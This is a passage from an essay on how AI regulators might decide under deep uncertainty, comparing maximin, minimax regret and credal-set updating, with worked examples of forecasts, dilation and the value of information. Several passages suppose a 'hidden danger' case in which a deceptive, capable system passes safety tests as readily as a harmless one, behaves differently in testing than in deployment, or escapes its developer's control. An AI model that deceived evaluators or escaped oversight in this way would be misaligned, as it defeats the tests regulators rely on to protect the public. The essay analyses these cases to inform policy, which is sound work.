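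Part of this failure comes from how Peden and colleagues applied the threshold. Their player pruned separately for bets on heads and bets on tails, which raised the lowest probability of both. After three heads and one tail, the player put heads at no less than 74% and tails at no less than 72%. It would therefore buy a bet on each at a price of 0.6, paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1. After 200 heads in a row, a player that started with every possible prior would still put the probability of heads anywhere from 75% to 100%. A regulator that pruned once, using the whole record, would avoid both problems. It would use a single set of priors for all its decisions, and it would have dropped a prior that fixed the chance of heads at 75%, because 200 heads in a row had a probability of about one in 10²⁵ under that prior.

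The games are also a poor model of decisions about catastrophe. The players made many small bets and could not go bankrupt, and the researchers ranked them by average profit, which is close to what Stan was trying to maximise. Every toss gave the players reliable information about the next one. The results are good evidence that wide sets perform poorly when decisions are frequent and mistakes are recoverable, as they might be for limited trials of AI systems with modest abilities. They are much weaker evidence about a release that could go disastrously wrong the first time.

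## The view that regulators should minimise the greatest regret

Savage thought maximin untenable because it ignores evidence, and suggested replacing it with a rule based on regret. In this sense, regret is a quantity and not a feeling. It is the gap between the value of the chosen option and the value of the best option available in the same state of the world. A decision-maker who follows minimax regret finds the greatest regret that each option could lead to and chooses the option for which this is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes the rule as

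min over c of max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)],

where w(c, s) is the value of option c in state s, and d ranges over all the available options. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that this rule and maximin are equivalent only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable result is the same in every state. In the regulator's example, the best achievable result is 10 if the system is harmless and 0 if it is dangerous, so the two rules can disagree.

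### Regret with and without a test

Under maximin, no test can have any value when the credal set contains every probability of danger from 0 to 1. With the same set, a regulator who minimises regret needs to consider only certain harmlessness and certain danger, because every plan has its greatest regret at one of them.

| Plan | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
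| Always permit | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always restrict | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Permit only if forecast A is clear | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Permit only if test B is clear | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Test B wrongly flags a tenth of harmless systems, for an average regret of 1, and clears a twentieth of dangerous ones, for an average regret of 5. Following it halves the greatest regret from 10 to 5. A maximin regulator would ignore the test, because the worst expected value is −5 for following it and 0 for restriction. Minimax regret gives a different answer because it counts restricting a harmless system as a regret of 10.

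Following forecast A has the same greatest regret as always restricting, so the forecast gives no gain. If permission is all or nothing, a test can help this regulator only if the share of dangerous systems it clears is less than the benefit divided by the loss. That limit is 10% here, which equals forecast A's miss rate.

Forecast A does better with the narrower set of priors from 0.01 to 0.5. A plan's regret under a prior is how far it falls short of the best plan under that prior. If the probability of danger is 0.01, the best plan is always to permit, which is worth 8.9. Permitting only after a clear verdict is worth 8.81, so its regret is 0.09. If the probability is 0.5, the best plan is to restrict, which is worth 0. Permitting only after a clear verdict is then worth −0.5, so its regret is 0.5. Always restricting has a regret of 8.9 under the prior of 0.01. A regulator who minimises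 the greatest regret would therefore follow forecast A and fall short of the best plan by at most 0.5. A maximin regulator with the same priors ignores the forecast to avoid losing 0.5, even though restricting could fall short of the best plan by 8.9.

### Partial permission

So far the regulator has had to permit a system fully or not at all. In earlier work on medical treatment, Manski showed that a planner who can divide a population between two treatments will do so to minimise the greatest regret. Either treatment might be the wrong one, and dividing people between them limits the harm from that mistake. Under maximin, the planner still gives everyone the same treatment.

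Suppose the regulator can permit a share x of use, which brings a benefit of 10x if the system is harmless and a loss of 100x if it is dangerous. If every probability of danger is possible and there is no forecast, the regret is 10(1 − x) if the system is harmless and 100x if it is dangerous. Raising x reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the greatest regret is lowest when the two are equal. This happens when x is 1/11, where both are about 9.09.

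With a forecast, the regulator can permit a share x after a clear verdict and nothing after an alarm. With b, L, h and d as before (the benefit, the loss, and the shares of harmless and dangerous systems that the forecast clears), the regret is b(1 − hx) if the system is harmless and Ldx if it is dangerous. Setting these equal gives

x = b/(hb + dL),

and the greatest regret is

b/(1 + r·b/L),

where r is h/d, the likelihood ratio of a clear verdict. Without a forecast r is 1, which gives 9.09 again. Forecast A has a ratio of 9, so the regulator permits about 53% of use after a clear verdict and the greatest regret falls to 5.26. With test B, the share is about 71% and the greatest regret is 3.57.

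The formula holds when dL is at least (1 − h)b, that is, when the expected loss from dangerous systems that pass is at least as large as the expected benefit lost to false alarms. Forecast A meets this condition, with an expected loss of 10 and an expected lost benefit of 1. If a test missed so few dangerous systems that the condition failed, the regulator would permit full use after a clear verdict and a small share of full use even after an alarm.

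Under this rule, any forecast whose clear verdict is evidence of harmlessness has some value. Even a weak forecast with a likelihood ratio of 2 would lower the greatest regret from 9.09 to 8.33. Under maximin with the same credal set, forecast A is still worth zero, because permitting any share x after a clear verdict has a worst expected value of −10x, so the regulator chooses x = 0.

The assumption that losses shrink in proportion to use is doubtful for catastrophes. If a dangerous system could escape its developer's control, releasing it to a tenth of the intended users might cause the whole loss. The regulator could avoid this problem by permitting full use with probability x, since the expected benefit and loss would then be proportional to x. But it would be deciding a matter of public safety by lottery, and after the lottery the regret could again be as high as 100. Partial permission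 makes most sense when the harm depends on the amount of use, as it might for errors in medical advice.

### When tests lose their value again

The calculations also assume that dangerous systems fail tests more often than harmless ones. Suppose the regulator adds hidden danger as a third possible state, in which the system would cause the same loss of 100 but forecast A would clear it 90% of the time. Let z be the overall probability that the regulator permits a harmless system, whatever the verdict. This is also the probability that it permits a system with hidden danger, because forecast A clears both equally often. The regret is 10(1 − z) if the system is harmless and 100z if the danger is hidden, so the greatest regret cannot fall below 9.09. The regulator could achieve 9.09 without a forecast, so forecast A is worth nothing. If permission is all or nothing, test B also loses its value,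 because following it would lead to a regret of 90 if the danger is hidden.

This example helps to explain the result that Parmigiani published in 1992. The theorem about payoff tables with three or more states also holds for regrets, so there is always some experiment that a person minimising regret would ignore. This contradicts Savage's claim that his objection to maximin did not apply to regret. In the regulator's example, harmlessness and hidden danger set the greatest regret. Forecast A can distinguish detectable danger from both of them, but it cannot distinguish them from each other. If there were only two states, any informative test would have to distinguish the two that set the greatest regret.

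Parmigiani also gave an example in which minimax regret has this flaw and maximin does not. This is possible because the two rules can depend on different states. If every option became worse by the same amount in one state, the regrets would not change, but that state might become the worst case under maximin.

Sadler replied in 2015 that minimax regret is much less pessimistic than maximin, because someone minimising regret would always pay for some experiment, at least a hypothetical one. In the three-state example, one such experiment could be an inspection of a system's internal workings that cleared 90% of harmless systems and only 10% of dangerous ones, whether or not the danger was hidden. It would bring the greatest regret back down to 5.26. Even a perfect inspection would be worthless to a maximin regulator whose credal set contained every prior.

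Sadler's reply shows that a useful experiment can be described, but not that anyone can carry it out. It still helps a regulator decide which research to fund. If several kinds of danger would cause equal losses, the r in the formula is the likelihood ratio for the kind that passes most often, so better detection of the other kinds would not reduce the greatest regret. A new method that cut the pass rate for hidden danger only from 90% to 80% would lower the greatest regret from 9.09 to about 8.99, and this regulator would still prefer it to a perfect test for detectable danger.

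Montiel Olea and colleagues accept that minimax regret can be ultrapessimistic in the technical sense. They think this is a bigger problem for maximin in realistic decisions, because other research has found many cases in which people who minimise regret make good use of data. But *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) points out that mainstream applications of the rule assume the data come from the same distribution the policy will apply to. This assumption fails when a system behaves differently in testing than in deployment.

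More than one plan may also minimise the greatest regret. With hidden danger included, the regulator could permit a share of 1/11 regardless of forecast A's result, or permit about 10% after a clear verdict and nothing after an alarm. Both plans have a greatest regret of 9.09, but if the danger is detectable, the first has a regret of 9.09 and the second only about 1. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, in the class of problems they study, infinitely many rules minimise the greatest regret when data leave enough doubt about which policy is better. All of these rules sometimes recommend a lottery or a partial rollout.

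Montiel Olea and colleagues give the example of a government that has only other countries' results to go on. If even the most similar country is different enough from its own, the government can minimise its greatest regret by looking only at that country's result. Under one of the tied rules, the share of people who get the policy rises in a straight line as that result improves, until everyone gets it. Under another, the share follows a smooth curve and never quite reaches 0% or 100%. The same result can therefore lead to different policies. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the tied rule that leads to lotteries or partial rollouts least often, since policymakers may be reluctant to use them.

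### Minimax regret in policy

Manski's recent defence of the rule starts with cases where the evidence fits several theories. Scientists often choose one of them, for example because it is the simplest, and policymakers then act as if it were true. Manski argues that a planner can instead consider every credible theory and choose a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Researchers decide which states are possible but leave society to decide which outcomes are good.

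Manski also thinks regret is a better measure of error than a conventional statistical test. The regret of a decision procedure is the probability that it leads to the wrong choice, multiplied by the loss from that choice. Following forecast A, for example, has a regret of 10% × 100 if the system is dangerous and 10% × 10 if it is harmless. A conventional test puts a fixed limit on the probability of one kind of error and takes no account of the loss from either kind. This is a good reason for a regulator to prefer regret to a standard such as 95% confidence. But expected value also takes account of the size of losses, so this is not a reason to prefer regret to expected value.

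Climate researchers use the rule because they cannot agree on a best model. Manski and the economists Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied it in 2021 to the trade-off between the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 possible states of the world and chooses the one whose greatest regret is smallest. As its title indicates, planning for uncertainty about the models favours faster cuts, so minimising regret doesn't always favour delay or compromise.

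*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the rule to AI. It models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customer services, initially in shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. A regulator can change these shares to reduce the probability of a catastrophe, but cannot delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months or reduce customer services beyond a set limit. In the main case, that limit is 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months in which the most advanced models are developed.

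The regulator has to choose fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether its progress depends on total computing power, whether it also speeds up capability research, and whether the danger continues once development ends. The regulator doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities. For each one, regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under the chosen shares than under the best shares for that possibility.

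The result depends on whether customers can use the computing power that becomes free when capability research ends:

| | Customers can use it | Customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 41% |
| Safety research | 14.5% | 14% |
| Customers | 35.5% | 45% |
| Greatest regret, in percentage points | 5.90 | 4.86 |

In the second case, the greatest regret would be 8.92 points if the regulator could take computing power only from customers.

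Most of the regret comes from the possibility that safety research also speeds up capability research. Extra safety work would then cause less delay and cost customers less, so an informed regulator would do more of it. In the ten possibilities without this effect, the chosen shares are within 0.15 points of the best ones. Gan calculates that, in the first case, knowing whether the effect exists would reduce the greatest regret from 5.90 points to zero, but knowing whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it.

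On Gan's figures, a maximin regulator would place no value on either piece of information, because neither would change its worst case. In that case, the danger continues after development ends, and the probability of catastrophe is 99.25% even with the best available shares. A regulator that minimises regret would instead focus on a question whose answer would change what it should do.

The 99.25% figure also shows that a policy with little regret can leave an enormous risk. The regret in that state is zero because no other available policy would have done better. Gan also warns that measuring regret in probabilities makes differences near certainty look small. With the starting shares, the probability of catastrophe in that state is 99.98%, so the chosen policy raises the chance of avoiding one from about 0.02% to 0.75%. Avoiding a catastrophe becomes more than thirty times as likely, but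 the difference in regret is less than one percentage point. All of these numbers depend on a scenario in which the starting shares have a 75% probability of leading to catastrophe, so they are better evidence about how the rule works than about the risk itself.

### Irrelevant options

Critics have objected since the 1950s that a person who minimises regret may reverse their preference between two options when a third becomes available, even if they don't choose the third. Suppose a developer has applied to release a system in the ordinary way, and the regulator has to permit or restrict it without a test. The greatest regret is 100 for permission and 10 for restriction, so the regulator restricts it. The developer then also proposes to publish the system for anyone to copy and modify, which would be worth 120 if the system is harmless and −130 if it is dangerous.

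| | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Permit ordinary release | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| Restrict | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The regulator now permits the ordinary release, even though it has rejected the new proposal and learned nothing about the danger. Its choice changed because adding the proposal increased the greatest possible regret from restriction. Under maximin or expected value, adding the proposal would not change how the regulator ranks the other two options.

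Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show how general this problem is. Adding an option with suitable payoffs can make any existing option the minimax-regret choice, as long as that existing option is best in at least one state. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any regret-based rule that avoids such reversals is equivalent to minimising expected cost with some fixed set of probabilities, so a planner cannot remove the problem with a small adjustment to the rule.

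*Econometrics For Decision Making* concludes that these reversals are not a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret. One possible defence is that a new opportunity changes how much a person gives up by doing nothing. This defence is reasonable when the person might take the opportunity, but less so in the developer's case, because permitting the ordinary release would not secure the 120 either, and its advantages and disadvantages compared with restriction have not changed. A regulator could limit the problem by fixing the list of options before developers apply, but it would then have to decide which options belong on the list.

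### Large losses and missing states

When the possible loss is very large, minimising regret leads to almost the same policy as maximin. Suppose that danger could have any probability, that hidden danger is impossible, and that the regulator can permit partial use. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, forecast A lowers the greatest regret only from 9.90 to 9.17, and the regulator permits about 9% of use after a clear verdict. If the loss is a million, the forecast lowers the greatest regret by about 0.0008, and the regulator permits about one ten-thousandth of use after a clear verdict. At that loss, a test would need a likelihood ratio of 100,000 to lower the greatest regret to 5, half the benefit of a harmless system. Many people would count extinction as a loss of at least a million, so few realistic tests for it could have much value under either rule.

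Narrowing the credal set doesn't necessarily help. With priors from 0.01 to 0.5 and a loss of 1,000, permitting only after a clear verdict from forecast A has a greatest regret of 45.5, compared with about 7.9 for always restricting. If permission is all or nothing, a regulator who minimises the greatest regret therefore ignores the forecast, as a maximin regulator would.

Very large benefits can dominate the decision in the same way. If somebody persuades the regulator that a harmless system might be worth 1,000 instead of 10, perhaps because it could cure many diseases, the share of use that minimises regret without a forecast rises from about 9% to about 91%. One extreme pessimist can determine the policy under maximin, whereas minimax regret also gives an extreme optimist influence. This is more balanced, but it gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

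When planners minimise the greatest regret, a few extreme scenarios can determine the result, as happened in Britain's electricity planning. Each year, the system operator recommends how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. For the winter of 2019–20, it considered 19 scenarios and arrived at 47.8 gigawatts by minimising regret. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone give the same figure. The other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting it, provided that none became more extreme than those two. A government-appointed expert panel later raised concerns about how extreme those two scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners who use the method to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities often make a similarly arbitrary choice of scenarios instead.

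Manski acknowledges that the list of states can include only possibilities that someone has thought of. A regulator also has to decide whether to include possibilities that nobody can test, such as hidden danger. If the regulator includes hidden danger and allows it any probability, forecast A loses all its value, however unlikely most experts think hidden danger is. If the regulator leaves it out, the forecast reduces the greatest regret by almost 4.

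A credal set allows a position between these two. Suppose the priors run from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss is 100 and permission is all or nothing. Following forecast A then has a lower greatest regret than restriction, as long as hidden danger makes up no more than about 21% of the danger under every prior.

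## Can free information leave a maximin decision-maker worse off?

In the examples so far, a forecast has sometimes been useless to a regulator but never harmful. With other credal sets, a free test result can leave a maximin decision-maker worse off than if they had never seen it. Whether it does depends on what they know about the test, and on whether they settle on a plan before the result arrives or decide afresh afterwards.

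### Dilation

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) repeats a simple example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, from always matching it to always differing. Before the first toss, the probability that the second will land heads is 1/2 under every prior. Suppose the first toss then lands heads. The second is certain to land heads if the tosses always match, and certain to land tails if they always differ, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1 across the priors. The range is the same if the first toss lands tails.

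This is dilation, in which the new range of probabilities contains the old one and extends beyond it, whatever the outcome of the observation. Prior-by-prior updating had the same effect in the three prisoners puzzle.

Each prior behaves normally on its own. Under a prior that gives the tosses a 90% chance of matching, the probability that the second lands heads becomes 90% if the first lands heads and 10% if it lands tails, which still averages to 50%. The range widens because different priors move in opposite directions after the same observation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) made the first systematic study of this effect in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. It can occur only if the credal set allows some dependence between the observation and the claim. If every prior treated the two tosses as independent, the probability that the second lands heads would stay at 50%.

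### A test that nobody knows how to read

Suppose exactly half of all AI systems of a certain kind are safe. A project that uses one of them gains 3 if the system is safe and loses 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or 1. A free test passes half of the systems, but nobody knows how its results relate to safety.

Let q be the probability that a system is safe if it passes. Since half of all systems pass and half are safe, the probability that a system is safe if it fails must be 1 − q. The credal set contains every value of q from 0 to 1. After a pass, the project is worth

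3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

and after a fail it is worth 3 − 4q. Either figure could be as low as −1. A maximin decision-maker who has seen the result therefore refuses the project, whatever the result was, and gets 0. Without the test they would have gone ahead, for an expected value of 1. The free test has cost them 1, and they would pay any smaller amount to avoid seeing the result.

Under every prior in the set, they do worse than if they had gone ahead, because going ahead regardless of the result is worth 1 whatever q is. Good's theorem therefore fails for this decision-maker, who uses the whole set, but it holds for anyone who uses a single prior from the set, so no such person would object to the test. If their q is between 1/4 and 3/4, they go ahead after either result, so the test is worth nothing. If their q is 1, they go ahead only after a pass and expect 1.5, so the test is worth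 0.5.

Forecast A could not leave the regulator worse off in this way, because the regulator knew the error rates but not the overall probability of danger, and the same prior was the most pessimistic after either verdict. Here the decision-maker knows the overall probability but not the error rates. The worst prior after a pass is the one where q is 0, and after a fail it is the one where q is 1. A decision-maker who refuses after either verdict is guarding against two possibilities that cannot both be true. Likelihood pruning would not help, because every prior gave a pass the same probability.

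### Planning ahead and deciding afterwards

Before the result arrives, the decision-maker has four plans to compare:

| Plan | Value if q = 0 | Value if q = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go ahead only after a pass | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Go ahead only after a fail | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Never go ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the best plan is to go ahead whatever the test shows. The test is worth nothing to someone who can commit to that plan, but it does them no harm, which agrees with Iskandar's proof about people who can commit to disregarding information. The test does harm someone who updates the set and applies maximin again, because they then abandon the plan they thought best.

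Bradley and Steele reach the same result with an urn version of this problem with the same payoffs. They assume that people cannot bind themselves, and so must predict what they will do later and choose now accordingly. They compare such a person to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the sirens' song would make him jump overboard. A maximin decision-maker who knows that they will refuse the project after either result has a similar reason to avoid the test.

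Bradley and Steele also compare the credal set to a committee. Suppose one member is sure that systems that pass the test are safe, and another is sure that they are unsafe. Each would welcome the test if they alone made the later decision. But each knows that the committee judges the project by the view of its most pessimistic member, and that one of them will expect a loss after either result. They can therefore both agree to pay to avoid learning the result.

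Grünwald and Halpern explain why the earlier plan conflicts with the later choice by describing two games against a bookie, whose gain is the decision-maker's loss. In the first game, the bookie picks a prior from the set before anyone sees the result, which for the AI project means picking a single value of q. A low q makes the project bad after a pass but good after a fail, so the bookie cannot hurt someone who always goes ahead. In the second game, the bookie picks after seeing the result, and can choose a q of 0 after a pass and 1 after a fail. Always going ahead would then lose 1 every time, so the decision-maker is right to refuse.

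Grünwald and Halpern prove that the best advance plan is the right strategy for the first game, both before and after the observation. Updating every prior and then applying maximin is the right strategy for the second game. On their account, someone who plans for one game and then acts as if playing the other has lost track of what the opponent knows.

For most AI tests, the first game is a better model than the second, since the relation between a test and safety doesn't change after the result is known. This is a good argument for a maximin regulator to stick to its plan. The second game may fit better if a developer can respond to the result, for example by removing safeguards from a system that has just passed.

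An earlier paper, Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss*, shows how large the loss can be. In its example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis after learning the patient's address. The doctor knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but not which ones. Suppose 90% of such patients have flu. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong 10% of the time. A doctor who updates the whole set of priors on the address can no longer rule out any probability of flu. Under maximin, this doctor's best option is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time however address and disease are related.

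Grünwald and Halpern's proof that ignoring the address is best in the worst case assumes that the set contains every possible connection and that the payoffs depend only on the disease. If the doctor knew even roughly which neighbourhoods had more tuberculosis, ignoring the address might no longer be best.

### A rule that permits looking

Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

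- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- A rational person may have a credal set instead of a single prior.
- Every plausible rule for deciding with a credal set sometimes allows people to pay to avoid free evidence.

They keep the second and third claims and weaken the first. In their view, a rule may sometimes allow people to avoid free evidence, but it should never require them to. Maximin fails this standard because it requires the decision-maker in the AI case to avoid the test if avoiding it costs less than 1.

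Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every prior. After the test, this rule excludes neither going ahead nor refusing, so the decision-maker cannot predict which they will do. Under the prior where q is 1, looking at the result could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the later choices. Not looking is worth 1, minus any payment. Since neither is sure to be better, the rule permits both. Bradley and Steele prove that it always permits people to look at free evidence.

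They also argue that no rule for credal sets can do better. Any such rule violates at least one of two standard conditions. The first is that a person can rank any two options. The second, called independence, is that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C. Maximin satisfies the first condition but not independence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1988 that anyone whose preferences reverse in such lotteries will pay to avoid information in some situation. The permissive rule satisfies independence but leaves some options unranked.

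This is an improvement for an individual who can live with having no answer, but a regulator still has to permit or restrict. If it restricts whenever the rule gives no answer, it will behave exactly like a maximin regulator in the AI case and have the same reason to avoid the test.

### An experiment with two urns

In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) tested whether people would give up money to avoid information of this kind. They ran the experiment with 115 participants at Heidelberg University in late 2019. Two urns each held 21 balls. In each urn, five balls were green and marked 1, and five were blue and marked 2. The other 11 were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportion.

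Each participant first chose between two bets on a ball from one urn. One bet paid €10 if the number was 1 or 2, and the other paid €10 if it was 3 or 4. Both paid €4 otherwise. The chances of winning were exactly 10/21 and 11/21, however the 11 balls were divided. Participants then chose between the same two bets on the other urn, but every payment was €0.50 higher and the experimenters had already drawn the ball and announced its colour. Finally, participants chose between the two bets they had picked.

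Learning the ball's colour makes the chances uncertain. If the ball is green, its number must be 1 or 3, and the chance that it is 3 could be anything from 0 to 11/16. Before the colour was announced, a bet on 3 or 4 was a hedge, because fewer balls marked 3 meant more marked 4. Similarly, going ahead with the AI project regardless of the test result hedges between the possible values of q, but only until the result is known.

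Kops and Pasichnichenko calculate how much a maximin player who cares only about expected winnings would need to be paid to accept the announcement. A player who thinks the urn holds between four and seven green balls marked 3 would need €0.48, so the extra €0.50 is just enough. One who thinks every division is possible would need about €1.27. A person with a single prior would always accept the announcement with the extra €0.50.

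In the experiment, 71 of the 115 participants (61.7%) gave up the money. Kops and Pasichnichenko used two further choices, similar to Ellsberg's, to identify the 39 participants who consistently avoided unknown probabilities. Of these, 30 (76.9%) gave up the money, as one would expect under maximin and similar rules. But 41 of the other 76 (54%) gave it up too, so a dislike of unknown probabilities explains only part of the behaviour.

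The design also measures avoidance indirectly. Participants already knew the colour when they made the final choice, so they were choosing between two bets, not deciding whether to learn something. Kops and Pasichnichenko have to assume that participants thought the two urns were alike and did not care which colour came up in order to infer that the information had negative value. Participants' estimates of the number of green balls gave no sign that they thought the urns differed.

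In the 2023 *Journal of Economic Theory* version of *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops again find that information can have a negative value when it makes hedging impossible. They did not find this when the information's reliability was ambiguous. That matters for AI because the announced colour was certain to be true, whereas people usually doubt the reliability of a forecast about a new kind of system. The experiments show that people will give up money to keep a hedge, but they are weak evidence that regulators would avoid doubtful forecasts.

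Another cautious rule can have the same effect. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, study people who know only part of the relation between a signal and the facts. When these people know nothing about the relative chances of several outcomes, they treat the outcomes as equally likely, then lower the resulting value if they dislike ambiguity. After the test, someone who doesn't dislike ambiguity would still value the AI project at 1, while someone who moderately dislikes ambiguity might value it at 0.4. The second person would go ahead with or without the test and so face the same gains and losses, yet would pay up to 0.6 to avoid knowing the result. A maximin decision-maker at least has a practical reason to pay, since the test would lead them to give up a project they now think worthwhile.

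### Whether dilation discredits credal sets

Some philosophers think the fault lies in credal sets themselves. Roger White published an influential argument for this in 2010, and Molinari sets it out in *Trust the Evidence* (2023). Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim, A, is true. An observer knows nothing about A. Jack paints over both sides of the coin so that the observer can't tell them apart. If A is true, Jack writes "A" on the heads side and "not A" on the tails side. If A is false, he swaps the labels.

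Before the toss, the observer's probability of heads is 1/2. Suppose the coin lands with "A" showing. It has then landed heads if A is true and tails if A is false, so the observer's probability of heads must equal their probability of A, which could be anything between 0 and 1. If "not A" is showing, the probability of heads must equal the probability that A is false, which is just as uncertain.

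White objects that the observer knows in advance that their probability of heads will soon range from 0 to 1. People should normally defer to what they will believe when they know more, so the observer should apparently adopt that range now, even though they know the coin is fair. Somebody with a single probability of 1/2 for A avoids this conflict because their probability of heads never changes.

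The philosopher James Joyce, defending credal sets in the same year, accepted the wide range. After seeing the label, the observer knows that heads and A are either both true or both false, but still has no idea whether A is true. Assigning heads a probability of exactly 1/2 would then require assigning A exactly 1/2 as well, which the evidence does not support.

Pedersen and Wheeler argue in *Demystifying Dilation* that examples like White's depend on an equivocation about independence. The toss is independent of A, so the label seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. But under a prior that gives A a probability of 90%, seeing "A" raises the probability of heads to 90%. Pedersen and Wheeler measure dependence by dividing the probability that two events happen together by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives 1 when the events are independent. For heads and the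 label "A", this figure is twice the probability of A, so it ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 2 across the credal set. The observer therefore regards the label as evidence that could count strongly for or against heads.

Molinari questions White's other assumption, that deferring to a later opinion means adopting its range of probabilities. Every prior in the observer's set already matches the average of its own later versions. Molinari proposes weaker principles of deference and proves that people with credal sets satisfy them.

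These replies seem to answer White about belief, since the wide range accurately reflects what the observer knows about a coin that has already landed. They are less helpful to the decision-maker with the AI project, who refuses it because of that range even though going ahead was worth 1 under every prior. Methods that prevent dilation would avoid this loss. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, for example, always used the most precise estimate available, which here would mean keeping the probability of safety at 1/2 and ignoring the test. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two other remedies, a different updating rule and a ban on credal sets that dilate. In their later paper, they say that dilation is not a good reason to abandon prior-by-prior updating.

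### When an AI forecast would dilate

The damage a test can do depends on how much the decision-maker knows about its meaning. Keep the same project and assume again that half of all systems are safe and half pass, but let the credal set contain a narrower range of values for q:

| Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail | Maximin choice after the result | Value of the test |
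|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | Refuse either way | −1 |
| 40% to 90% | 10% to 60% | Go ahead only after a pass | −0.7 |
| 50% to 100% | 0% to 50% | Go ahead only after a pass | −0.5 |
| 60% to 90% | 10% to 40% | Go ahead only after a pass | −0.3 |
| 80% to 90% | 10% to 20% | Go ahead only after a pass | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50% | Go ahead either way | 0 |

The test dilates the probability of safety when q could be anything from 0% to 100%, from 40% to 90%, or from 50% to 100%, because the original probability of 50% lies inside both new ranges. When q runs from 60% to 90%, there is no dilation, since a pass raises the probability of safety and a fail lowers it under every prior. The test still leaves the decision-maker worse off by 0.3. After a fail, going ahead is worthwhile only if the probability of safety is above 25%, which is true under some priors but not others. Bradley and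 Steele remark that the problem cases apparently all involve dilation, but this case suggests that the problem can also arise just because the best action after a result depends on the prior.

An AI forecast would dilate a probability if people knew that probability fairly precisely beforehand but did not know whether the forecast's verdicts were good or bad news. The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A pass could be bad news if a capable, deceptive system passed more reliably than a harmless but clumsy one, and a reassuring forecast might lead developers to relax their safeguards. Hidden danger alone would make a pass uninformative at worst, which corresponds to the range from 50% to 100%. Forecast A and test B would not dilate a probability, because their error rates were assumed to be known, and neither would a forecast that everyone knew to be pure guesswork.

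A decision-maker can learn from experience what a test's results mean. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern work out how this happens for someone with a single prior. Suppose the person knows that half of all systems are safe, and treats every pass rate as equally likely, both for safe systems and for unsafe ones. When the first system passes, its probability of being safe stays at 50%. If it turns out to be safe and the next system also passes, the next system's probability of being safe rises to about 57%. With few cases, this person can do worse than someone who ignores the test, but with enough cases their estimates approach the truth. A credal set that contained every possible prior about the pass rates would not narrow at all, an effect known as belief inertia.

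Dilation does no harm to a regulator who would have restricted anyway. With priors from 0.01 to 0.5 and the payoffs used for forecast A, a maximin regulator restricts the system both before and after any forecast it cannot interpret. A regulator with good statistics has the most to lose. Suppose long experience shows that exactly 5% of a type of system are dangerous, so that permitting one is worth 4.5. A new forecast clears half of them, and nobody knows how its verdicts relate to danger. All the dangerous systems might be in the half it clears or in the half it flags, so after either verdict the probability of danger could be anything from 0% to 10%. That range extends above the threshold of 9.1%, so the regulator restricts every system and loses the 4.5 it would have gained from each.

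The loss is smaller if the forecast flags fewer systems. If it flags only a tenth of them, the probability that an unflagged system is dangerous is at most about 5.6%, so the regulator still permits unflagged systems. The regulator restricts the flagged systems and loses 1 in the worst case, where all of them are harmless.

A regulator that makes a new decision after every test result is also easy to manipulate. Anyone wanting to block a system could run a test that nobody knew how to interpret and publish the result, whatever it was. The regulator could prevent this by announcing in advance that it will disregard any test with unmeasured error rates. It might then have to permit a system that had just failed a well-publicised test and explain why it ignored the result.

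## Is there a safe option?

In the regulator's example, restriction has usually been worth 0 under every prior, which limits the value of a forecast under maximin. Many opponents of AI restrictions deny that such a safe option exists. They argue that a country that restricts its own developers could lose its lead to a dangerous rival or give up benefits that would have saved many lives.

### A choice between two catastrophes

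| | System is dangerous | Rival deploys first |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | −100 | +10 |
| Restrict | 0 | −100 |

In the right-hand column the system is harmless, but if the regulator restricts it, a rival country releases its own system first and uses the lead to do great harm. If the credal set contains every probability for these two states, permission and restriction each guarantee only −100. The regulator can do better with a lottery that permits the system with probability 10/21 (about 48%), which has an expected value of about −47.6 in both states.

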